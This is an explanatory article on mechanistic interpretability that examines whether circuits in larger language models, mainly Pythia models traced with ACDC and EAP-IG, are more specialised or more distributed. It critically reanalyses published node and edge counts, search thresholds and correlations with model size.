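# Do larger language models use more specialised or more distributed circuits for the same capability?

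## Circuits, and what it means to compare them across model sizes

A circuit is a small part of a language model's internal machinery that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the internal mechanisms of neural networks relate to their behaviour, have traced circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, picking a year later than a given one and making a verb agree with its subject. Much of this work used small models, because tracing a circuit takes many experiments and each one takes more computation in a large model. Whether the results hold for larger models depends on how circuits change as models grow. A larger model might do the same task with more parts, with more specialised parts, or with the work spread thinly over a great many parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their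 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand of how they do it may widen with scale.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each part of the model reads from the running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

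Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, collects information from the positions with large weights and writes it into the stream. If x is the stream that enters an attention layer and hⱼ(x) is the output of head j, the layer updates the stream to x + Σⱼ hⱼ(x). Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the rest of the sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back along a fixed direction. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons count as components, parts that a researcher can switch off or replace separately.

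### One task, worked through

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers score it by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 such sentences through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and found an average logit difference of 3.56. For a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

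Researchers find the components behind this number by ablating them, one at a time or in groups. Ablating a component means switching it off or replacing its output to see what the model loses. The crudest method sets the output to zero, but later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name matters but preserves the information that a name is in that position.

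Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs: a clean run on the original sentence, a run on a corrupted sentence, and a run that repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other. For IOI, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the corrupted sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. If patching a corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference, the component was necessary in the clean run. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the original answer.

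A circuit needs connections as well as components. The computational graph of a model has the components as its nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another wrote. Since each component reads the sum of everything before it, an edge runs to nearly every later component, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit keeps a few of these. To test it, researchers run the clean sentence, feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit and read off the score m. Hanna and colleagues normalise this as

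faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the full model's score on clean inputs and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the whole model.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads together detect the repetition by another route. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. Ablating all the attention heads outside the circuit left 87% of the logit difference.

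A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still omit components the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. One circuit alone would pass the faithfulness test, so a researcher who ran only that test would report half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which is whether the circuit and the full model still agree after the same ablations in both. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of this test. When some sets of heads were ablated, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

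Even the size of this one circuit depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the count doesn't include any.

### How a program finds the circuit

Tracing 26 heads by hand takes a long time, so comparisons across model sizes rely on automatic methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it patches the incoming edges one by one and deletes an edge if patching it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold τ. When the task was to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

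ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the loss at the clean input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found it competitive with ACDC at recovering known circuits, although its estimates tracked the true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27 on one small model). The loss can also be flat at the clean input even where the edge matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed a variant, EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several inputs, usually five, blended between the corrupted and the clean one. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance, with an initial search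 range of up to 5% of the edges. This rule leaves up to a fifth of the performance unexplained. If a large model spreads part of a task over many tiny contributions, the search will drop them.

### Features and superposition

Engineers built the model out of heads and neurons, but it need not represent its input in those units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in its activations. They trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference,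 since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network in superposition is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. If so, a network that really is larger should have room to untangle its features, and its neurons should respond to fewer unrelated things. This is a hypothesis, and they say it is very unclear how far results from toy models generalise. It is also hard to test, because their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which already assumes that neurons specialise as networks grow.

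A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to separate overlapping features. As described in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it takes an activation vector h with D entries, computes a code z = f(Wₑh + bₑ) with K entries, where K is much larger than D, and reconstructs h from z. A training constraint keeps all but a few entries of z at or near zero for any one input, and researchers interpret each entry as a candidate feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that these features were easier to interpret than those found by comparable methods. But the researcher chooses K, so the number of features an SAE finds depends partly on that choice.

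### The Pythia suite

Models of different sizes usually differ in much besides size. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released a family of models meant to remove as many of these other differences as possible. Its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The release includes 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, and a second set of eight models trained on a version of the text without near-duplicates. No other public family offered all of this when Pythia came out, so most of the comparisons across sizes use it.

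The control is imperfect. The models were all trained on the same number of tokens, which is over 4,000 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model, so the small models have had far more training for their size. The numbers of layers and heads also don't increase consistently with model size. The 1.0B model has 16 layers of 8 heads, while the 410M model has 24 layers of 16. Finally, patterns found within Pythia may not hold in other model families, a limit that Tigges and colleagues acknowledge for their own study.

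### More parts, a larger share, narrower parts, spare parts

As models get larger, a circuit can gain parts while making up a smaller share of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence, and must supply the next token. The table gives the retained fraction, which is the share of the model's edges that a circuit keeps, averaged over their circuits. The last column multiplies this fraction by the total number of edges to give the average number kept.

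| Model | Layers × heads | Width | Edges in graph | Retained fraction | Edges kept (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 × 8 | 512 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| 160M | 12 × 12 | 768 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| 410M | 24 × 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| 1.0B | 16 × 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

From 70M to 410M, the circuit grows almost ninefold while its share of the model falls to a seventh of its earlier value, so it becomes larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the model. The 410M and 1.4B models have graphs of the same size, because extra width adds no heads, and between these two models the circuit's size and share both fall by about a third. Part of that fall may come from the method, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and the 1.4B circuit's predictions differed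 more from the full model's than the 410M circuit's did. Edge counts from different studies are even harder to compare. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, but GPT-2 small has nearly three times as many edges in the count above, because that count gives every head three separate inputs and because the heads and MLP block in each Pythia layer run in parallel, with no edge between them.

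Neither number measures how dedicated the components are, so researchers also measure selectivity, which is how narrow a range of inputs a component responds to, and causal specificity, which is how much ablating it harms one task while sparing others. They measure concentration separately, by how few components they must ablate to destroy most of the performance. If it takes many, the task is distributed. Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job, so losing one reduces performance only slightly.

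A circuit can be both specialised and distributed. Suppose that in a small model four heads each contribute a quarter of the logit difference on IOI, and that the same heads also copy place names and quoted words in a dozen other tasks. In a large model, a hundred heads contribute 1% each, and none of them does anything outside IOI. The large model's circuit is then both more distributed and more specialised than the small model's. Now change the large model so that each of the hundred heads handles a different one of a hundred first names. Ablating the head for Mary now removes the whole logit difference on sentences about Mary, but ablating a head still removes 1% on average over the dataset, so that average does not distinguish the two versions of the large model.

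### Four explanations of a bigger count

A study may find more components in a larger model's circuit, or more features in its activations, for several reasons. The larger model may have spare copies of the same parts (redundancy), or it may divide the task more finely, with separate parts for narrower cases. The difference may instead come from architecture or training that happens to vary with size, as when a newer model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Or the researcher may have used a more sensitive method on the larger model, such as a lower threshold or a larger SAE. These explanations predict different results when researchers ablate components, exchange circuits between conditions (for example common and rare words), or use the same method and settings on both models.

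| Explanation | Ablating the extra components | Swapping circuits between conditions | Holding the instrument fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Little loss one at a time, heavy loss all together | Each circuit works in the other condition | Excess remains; repeated searches pick different copies |
| Finer specialisation | Heavy loss on a few inputs, none on the rest | Each circuit works best in its own condition | Excess remains; repeated searches pick the same parts |
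| Architecture or training | Losses follow the design and data, whatever the parameter count | No prediction of its own | Excess remains, but goes away between models matched in design and training |
| Stronger instrument | Little loss, singly or together | Each circuit works in the other condition | Excess shrinks or disappears |

Bayat Makou and colleagues did the swap within single models. They extracted separate circuits for the copying task from rarer and from more common tokens, and the circuits differed in their edges, which looks like specialisation. They then took the edges found only in one frequency band's circuit, added them to the edges that all the circuits shared, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, depending on the model, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly their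 own band. They call this phantom specialisation. The test can detect real specialisation, since it found both mechanisms in small transformers that they had trained to follow two different rules. However, it cannot detect specialisation inside a component, because it only adds and removes edges.

It is hard to measure circuits the same way in models of different sizes. The same threshold can give different faithfulness in two models, and the same SAE size is large for a narrow model but small for a wide one. In the copying study, moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed the measured transfer between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. The choice of method matters too. At equal circuit size, in models above 160M parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy on this task, while ACDC circuits recovered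 79% to 99%. The search settings alone could therefore produce a twofold difference in circuit size between two models.

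## Counting the parts of a circuit as the model grows

The most direct way to test whether circuits grow with model size is to extract the circuit for the same task from each model in a family and count its parts. Tigges and colleagues did this for Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found more nodes in the circuits of larger models. In the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, the trend depends on the task. The number of edges peaks at 410 million parameters and then drops on one task, but keeps rising as the models grow on another. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what the researchers counted and when their search stopped removing edges.

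### Node counts on four tasks

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can learn, including IOI. In the greater-than task, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and its score is the total probability of the endings 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32. In the gendered-pronoun task, it continues "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", and the score is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". In the subject-verb agreement task, it should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and the score is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. The corrupted versions change the start year to 1701, for example, or "keys" to "key".

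For each model and task, they ran EAP-IG on all 154 training snapshots and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reached 80% of the model's performance. They then counted the circuit's nodes, which are attention heads and MLP blocks, averaged the counts over training and correlated the averages with model size. The number of passes EAP-IG needs doesn't depend on model size, which made it feasible to find some 3,000 circuits, but the 6.9B and 12B models still required too much compute.

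| Task | Score | Sentences | Correlation with model size | 95% interval for five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 200 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 70 | 0.72 | −0.44 to 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Probability difference | 200 | 0.72 | −0.44 to 0.98 |
| Gendered pronouns | Logit difference | 70 | 0.60 | −0.60 to 0.97 |

All the correlations are positive. By the end of training, all the models except the 70M one had reached about the same score on each task, so larger circuits were not associated with better performance.

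However, each correlation is based on very few models, probably five and at most six. In the version that Tigges and colleagues presented at a workshop in August 2024, the graphs show five models up to 2.8B (70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B) and omit Pythia-1.0B. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does. The last column of the table gives the range of true correlations consistent with each result if it uses five points, calculated with the standard approximation. For IOI and agreement, the range runs from moderately negative to almost perfectly positive. The four tasks are not independent tests either, because they share the same models. The result also depends heavily on the 2.8B model, which is so much larger than the others that it alone accounts for 63% of the variance in parameter count.

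Another problem with the IOI correlation is that the node counts include Pythia-70M, which Tigges and colleagues left out of their analysis of the IOI algorithm because it does not learn IOI. It has the smallest IOI circuit, and excluding it would leave four points in the correlation. When a model can hardly do a task, 80% of its performance is a very low target, so a circuit that meets it is little evidence of how the model does the task.

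Averaging over training matters less. Circuits from early in training mean little because the model can't yet do the task, but only 14 of the 154 snapshots date from before 8 billion tokens, and name-mover heads had emerged across the models by then. The average does hide large changes in circuit size later in training. Tigges and colleagues report that some circuits stayed the same size while others grew and shrank considerably, with no clear pattern by model or task.

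### More components to choose from

These are raw counts, and a larger model has more components available. Pythia-70M has 48 heads and 6 MLP blocks, so a circuit in it can have at most 54 components, while one in Pythia-2.8B can have up to 1,056. If a circuit had 40 components in the small model and 200 in the large one, it would be five times as big, but its share of the model's components would fall from 74% to 19%.

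Across the five models, the number of available components correlates with parameter count at 0.95. If every circuit contained exactly a tenth of its model's components, circuit size would also correlate with model size at 0.95, which is higher than any of the four correlations in the table. The published correlations are compatible with circuits containing either a constant or a falling share of the components as models grow.

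Tigges and colleagues nevertheless describe the growth as "a diffusion of the roles in attention heads", meaning that a larger model uses more heads of the same kind and that the heads do not necessarily become more specialised. The node count alone can't establish this, because it would rise just as much if each additional head handled a narrower case. They did score the heads in each circuit for behaviours such as name moving, but they normalised the totals over each model's training. The resulting curves show when a behaviour emerged but can't be used to compare how many heads had it in different models. The pronoun and agreement tasks also depend mostly on MLP blocks and involve little attention-head activity, so a change in the roles of heads would explain little of the growth in those circuits.

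Head counts can differ widely even between models of the same layout, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while the diagram of the Pythia-160M circuit by Tigges and colleagues shows 14. Part of the gap is real, since the Pythia circuit has no duplicate-token heads, but part may come from the studies' different rules for including a head. Because counts can differ nearly twofold between models of similar size, a similar difference between a small model and a large one is weaker evidence of an effect of size.

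### Why the retained fraction falls

One way to correct for model size is to measure the fraction of possible edges that the circuit retains. On the copying task, this fraction fell from about 30% in the 70M model to about 3% in the 1.4B model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits become sparser with scale. But the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of components, and the fraction would fall from this alone.

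The size of the graph follows from the model's layout. A Pythia model with L layers of H heads has L(H + 1) components, since each layer also has one MLP block. The heads and the MLP block in a layer run in parallel, so each component reads from the token embedding and from every component in earlier layers. The total number of edges is

(H + 1)² × L(L − 1)/2 + 2L(H + 1) + 1.

The first term counts pairs of components in different layers. The second counts one edge from the embedding to each component and one from each component to the output. The last counts the direct edge from the embedding to the output. For the 70M model, with 6 layers of 8 heads, this gives 81 × 15 + 108 + 1 = 1,324. The formula also reproduces the other four graph sizes that Bayat Makou and colleagues list. The formula does not include width, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges.

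The next table shows the circuits used to choose each model's ACDC threshold. Their edge counts differ by at most about 7% from the averages given earlier. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and 0 means they are identical.

| Model | Components | Edges in graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Edges kept per component | Threshold τ (× 10⁻³) | KL divergence |
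|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 8.1 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 9.0 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1.0B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 941 | 6.5 | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 5.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share of edges in the circuit falls by a factor of nearly 13, while the number of edges per component falls only from 8 to 5. A circuit that used every component in the model and kept eight edges for each would contain 33% of the edges in the 70M graph and 4% of those in the 410M graph, almost exactly the shares in the table. So a falling share of edges does not imply that the circuit uses a smaller share of the model's components. To find that out, a researcher would have to count the components in each circuit and divide by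 the number available.

The number of edges kept follows the size of the model's full graph more closely than its parameter count. It rises up to Pythia-410M, drops by almost three quarters at Pythia-1.0B and then recovers to about 60% of the peak. Pythia-1.0B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so its full graph has about an eighth as many edges.

Pythia-1.0B also has larger components. Its attention heads have 256 dimensions each (model width divided by number of heads), compared with 64 in the 70M, 160M and 410M models and 128 in the 1.4B model. One head in Pythia-1.0B could therefore do the work of several in Pythia-410M, so a circuit with fewer, wider heads does not necessarily do less. Each MLP block also counts as one component, whether it has 2,048 neurons, as in the 70M model, or 8,192, as in the 1.4B model. If a task used four times as many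 neurons in the larger model's blocks, the node and edge counts would not change.

### What one step of the threshold does

The 410M and 1.4B models differ mainly in width, so they are the closest to a controlled comparison in this set. The 1.4B circuit has fewer edges, which suggests that extra width lets a model do the task with fewer connections. But the two searches used different thresholds, which could also affect the number of edges.

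Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds on each model, from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁶, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. They discarded any threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, then chose one of the rest. The thresholds they chose for the 410M and 1.4B models are one step apart, and a single step changes the size of a circuit two- to threefold. At the 410M model's threshold, the 1.4B circuit would therefore have roughly 4,200 to 6,300 edges, more than the 410M circuit. The published 1.4B circuit is also less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.50 against 0.29 for the 410M circuit, so its smaller size may reflect harder pruning more than a more compact mechanism.

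The same adjustment affects the comparison across the whole family. The 160M and 1.4B models already share a threshold of 0.63 × 10⁻³, and the other three are one step away. At that threshold, the 410M circuit would shrink to between 1,200 and 1,700 edges, and the 1.0B circuit would grow to between 1,900 and 2,800. The peak at 410M would disappear, and the edge count would no longer follow the size of the graph. These estimates are rough because the two- to threefold factor is approximate. The fall in the retained fraction is more certain, because the graph grows 61-fold between the 70M and 1.4B models, far more than one threshold step could offset.

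Using the same threshold for every model also makes the comparison unfair, because the threshold limits the damage from removing one edge, and a larger graph has more edges to remove. In the 1.4B model, ACDC removed about 78,500 edges with a total KL divergence of 0.50, or 0.000006 per edge on average, which is 1% of the threshold. In the 70M model, it removed 888 edges at an average of 17% of the threshold. Much of the larger circuit's loss may therefore have come from removing many edges that each contributed very little. If so, the edge count makes the larger model's circuit look more concentrated than it is.

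The 70M and 1.0B models share a threshold, as do the 160M and 1.4B models. In both pairs, the larger model's graph is about seven times the size of the smaller's, and its circuit's KL divergence is roughly double. The circuit grows by a factor of 2.2 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. Bringing the larger models down to the KL divergence of the smaller ones would require putting edges back. At equal faithfulness, the larger models' circuits would therefore be bigger than the published counts suggest, though these numbers don't show by how much.

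### Other searches and another task

Fixing faithfulness instead of the threshold, as Tigges and colleagues did with their 80% target, avoids this problem. But the count then depends on how well the search ranks the edges. If the ranking is poor, the search has to include many unimportant edges before it has all the important ones.

On the copying task, EAP-IG's ranking gets worse as the models get larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP-IG circuit that recovered about half of the full model's accuracy. It needed 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit in the 70M model, twice as many in the 160M model, three times as many in the 410M and 1.0B models, and five times as many in the 1.4B model. Even then, the EAP-IG circuit in the 1.4B model completed only 60% of the sequences correctly, against 88% for the ACDC circuit.

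Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG throughout, so if its ranking deteriorates in the same way on their tasks, some of the growth in their node counts comes from the search method. The ranking may not deteriorate there, because copying random tokens is an unusual task and researchers developed EAP-IG on tasks closer to those Tigges and colleagues studied. Running ACDC on IOI at several model sizes would settle the question but would take some compute. The copying study used about 736 GPU-hours for its 75 circuits.

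Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of their study using a subject-verb agreement task, with ACDC and the same five models. Each prompt puts a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the model must choose between "is" and "are". The circuits kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy on average. They are far smaller than the copying circuits, and their edge counts rise with each increase in parameter count. The table lists the edge counts for both tasks.

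| Model | Copying, ACDC | Copying, ACDC at a common threshold (rough) | Copying, EAP-IG at about half accuracy (approx.) | Agreement, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 436 | 870–1,300 | 650 | 30 |
| 160M | 1,399 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 99 |
| 410M | 3,465 | 1,200–1,700 | 10,400 | 133 |
| 1.0B | 941 | 1,900–2,800 | 2,800 | 151 |
| 1.4B | 2,095 | 2,100 | 10,500 | 386 |

Between the 410M and 1.4B models, whose graphs are identical, the agreement circuit almost triples while the published copying circuit shrinks by 40%. Over all five models, the correlation between edge count and parameter count is 0.90 for agreement and 0.18 for copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the thresholds for agreement in a separate sweep, so one step in the threshold could account for much of the rise between these two models, but not for the whole rise from 30 edges to 386. Every column ends higher than it starts,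 so some growth in edge count between 70M and 1.4B seems fairly secure. These columns don't establish that the growth is steady, or how fast it is.

The agreement results also show that graph size can't fully explain the number of edges in a circuit. The 1.0B model has a slightly smaller graph than the 160M model, but its agreement circuit has 50% more edges. The agreement circuit's share of the graph's edges falls from 2.3% in the 70M model to 0.5% in the 1.4B model, with a low of 0.2% in the 410M model. On both tasks, the largest model's circuit has more edges than the smallest model's, but those edges make up a smaller share of its graph.

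Another objection to the correlations with model size comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who warn that pooling models of different sizes can produce spurious associations and name the study by Tigges and colleagues as an example. In their own data, they compared a circuit's share of the model with the proportion of edges that appeared under every kind of input. The two correlated at 0.96 across all the models, but at an average of only 0.01 within single models. The pooled correlation was high because both quantities varied from model to model. A study of scale has to compare models, so it can only limit this problem by using models that differ in as little else as possible. The Pythia sizes differ in depth, number of heads and width all at once.

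### The score, the inputs and the unit

The choice of score also affects the count. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by 4, which gives probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. A circuit that recovers 80% of this logit difference still recovers 96% of the difference in probability. A circuit that recovers only 80% of the probability difference has a logit difference of about 2, half of the model's. When a model is confident, an 80% target is therefore much easier to meet in probabilities than in logits, and the search can stop with a smaller circuit. Tigges and colleagues used logits for two tasks but probabilities for greater-than and agreement, because those two have several correct answers. This makes their counts hard to compare between tasks, and also between models that differ in confidence.

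KL divergence is more demanding in another way, because it covers the whole vocabulary. In IOI, a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount doesn't change the logit difference. But it changes the probability of every other word, so a search based on KL divergence may keep the component's edges when a search based on the logit difference would drop them.

The choice of corrupted input also affects which components are counted. Tigges and colleagues changed only the second "John" in the IOI sentence to "Mary". Everything before that word is the same in both versions, so components compute the same thing there, and EAP-IG gives that computation a score of zero. If the corruption replaced all the names, some of that earlier computation would enter the circuit.

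The choice of words also changes the size of the circuit. On the copying task, circuits for rarer words were larger than those for very common words in every model except the smallest. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words contained 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for very common words. The agreement task did not show this pattern.

A count of nodes and a count of edges measure different things, and the gap between them widens with scale. A component is included in the node count if the circuit contains even one of its edges. If a researcher then tests the circuit as a set of components, all of their outgoing edges stay intact, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to a model's circuits for all the kinds of input, and tested them once on their own and once with every other outgoing edge of the same components. The extra edges raised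 accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model.

In the larger model, a list of components can seem to explain the behaviour almost completely even when the selected connections between them recover little of it. Counting nodes could therefore give a compact circuit where counting edges gives a large one. The edges selected also vary more between runs in the larger model. About 70% of the edges appeared in all three runs on the same kind of input in the 70M model, but only 21% to 27% did in the 1.4B model, although the resulting circuits worked equally well. The edge count from one run is therefore the size of one workable circuit, and a large model may contain many more edges that could have been used instead.

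### Circuits in models above three billion parameters

The comparisons within Pythia stop at 2.8B for nodes and 1.4B for edges, but researchers have found circuits in larger models using methods that scale better than ACDC. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Edge Pruning, and applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model. Edge Pruning gives every edge an adjustable weight, or mask, and optimises all the masks together by gradient descent to switch off as many edges as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. This joint optimisation may keep a group of edges that matter only in combination, which a ranking of single edges can miss.

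A circuit from a 13-billion-parameter model shows that a search can find a sparse explanation at that size. It also sets an upper limit on how many edges are needed to reach the chosen level of performance on that task. It can't show whether that number is higher than in smaller models. Knowing that the circuit keeps a very small fraction of the edges doesn't settle this either, because a model with more layers and heads can have millions of possible edges. One tenth of a percent of two million edges is 2,000 edges, about as many as ACDC kept in Pythia-1.4B.

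Other results from larger models have the same limitation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), which found that Llama-2 7B uses several parallel pathways to write the answer when it reasons step by step, each collecting information from a different part of the text. This is a clear case of distributed work in a fairly large model, but a smaller Llama model would need the same analysis to show whether the number of pathways grows with size. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) studied two models of different sizes, GPT-2 small and Llama-2 7B, and found shared subcircuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. Those models come from different developers and also differ in design and training data, so size would be only one possible cause of any difference in their circuits.

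Code Llama also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version. Running Edge Pruning on both versions, with the same prompts and the same faithfulness target, would give a comparison within one family at sizes well above those Pythia studies have covered. Two models would still be limited evidence of a trend. Because the larger model has more layers and heads, the comparison would need to report circuit size both as a raw count and as a share of the available components.

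## When circuits in two models are the same mechanism

A larger circuit can still do a task in the same way as a smaller one. If Pythia-2.8B completes IOI sentences with more name-mover heads than Pythia-160M, but those heads take their information from the same kinds of earlier heads, an analysis of the small model also explains the large one. That analysis doesn't explain the large model if the extra components follow a different procedure. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a definition of "the same" that works for models with different numbers of components.

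### Components, algorithm and behaviour

Two circuits have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have the same algorithm if they also compute the same intermediate results and combine them in the same way. They have the same components if corresponding heads and MLP blocks carry out each step.

Two models can behave the same way but use different mechanisms. Suppose a network must answer 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. It could compute "a or b" and "a and b", and answer 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", and answer 1 when either is true. Both procedures give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so only their intermediate values distinguish them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a similar case in language models from Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models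 can produce superficially similar repetitions through qualitatively different internal computations.

It is hard to define which components match across models. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that an attention head's index within its layer is arbitrary. If a developer retrains a model from different random starting weights, any other head in the layer may end up doing that head's job. Models of different sizes don't even have the same set of heads. Researchers can therefore compare components one by one only within a single model, for example between two snapshots from its training.

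Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing models. Heads in two models might perform the same function (the functional axis), emerge at the same point in training (developmental), sit at a similar depth (positional), interact with the same kinds of other components (relational) or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights (configurational). Shared function is the minimum, and a shared algorithm also requires the relational axis, because the heads must pass information to one another in the same way.

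Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, correspond across models on four of the five axes. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths and work with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a summary of the paper for general readers, Trott knows of no research on whether they also correspond on the fifth axis, weight space.

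### The IOI algorithm from 160M to 2.8B

Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia models of different sizes use the same algorithm for IOI. They analysed the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and found three steps resembling those in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated "John", S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. In the last step, copy-suppression heads also lower the logits of names that have already appeared.

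They measured each step by path patching, which isolates the effect that one head has through another. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered one and stores what every head outputs. In a new run on the original sentence, all heads keep their stored outputs except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. The researcher records what the receiving heads now compute, inserts only those values into a last run on the original sentence, and reads off the change in the logit difference. For each step, Tigges and colleagues then calculated

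share explained = Σ |effects of the heads of the expected type| / Σ |effects of all heads|.

| Step | Receiver | Heads of the expected type | How a head qualifies | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | The logits | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Scores above 10% on a test of copying or of copy suppression | Above 70% |
| Steering the name movers | Name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads | Ablating its positional signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" | Generally above 50% |
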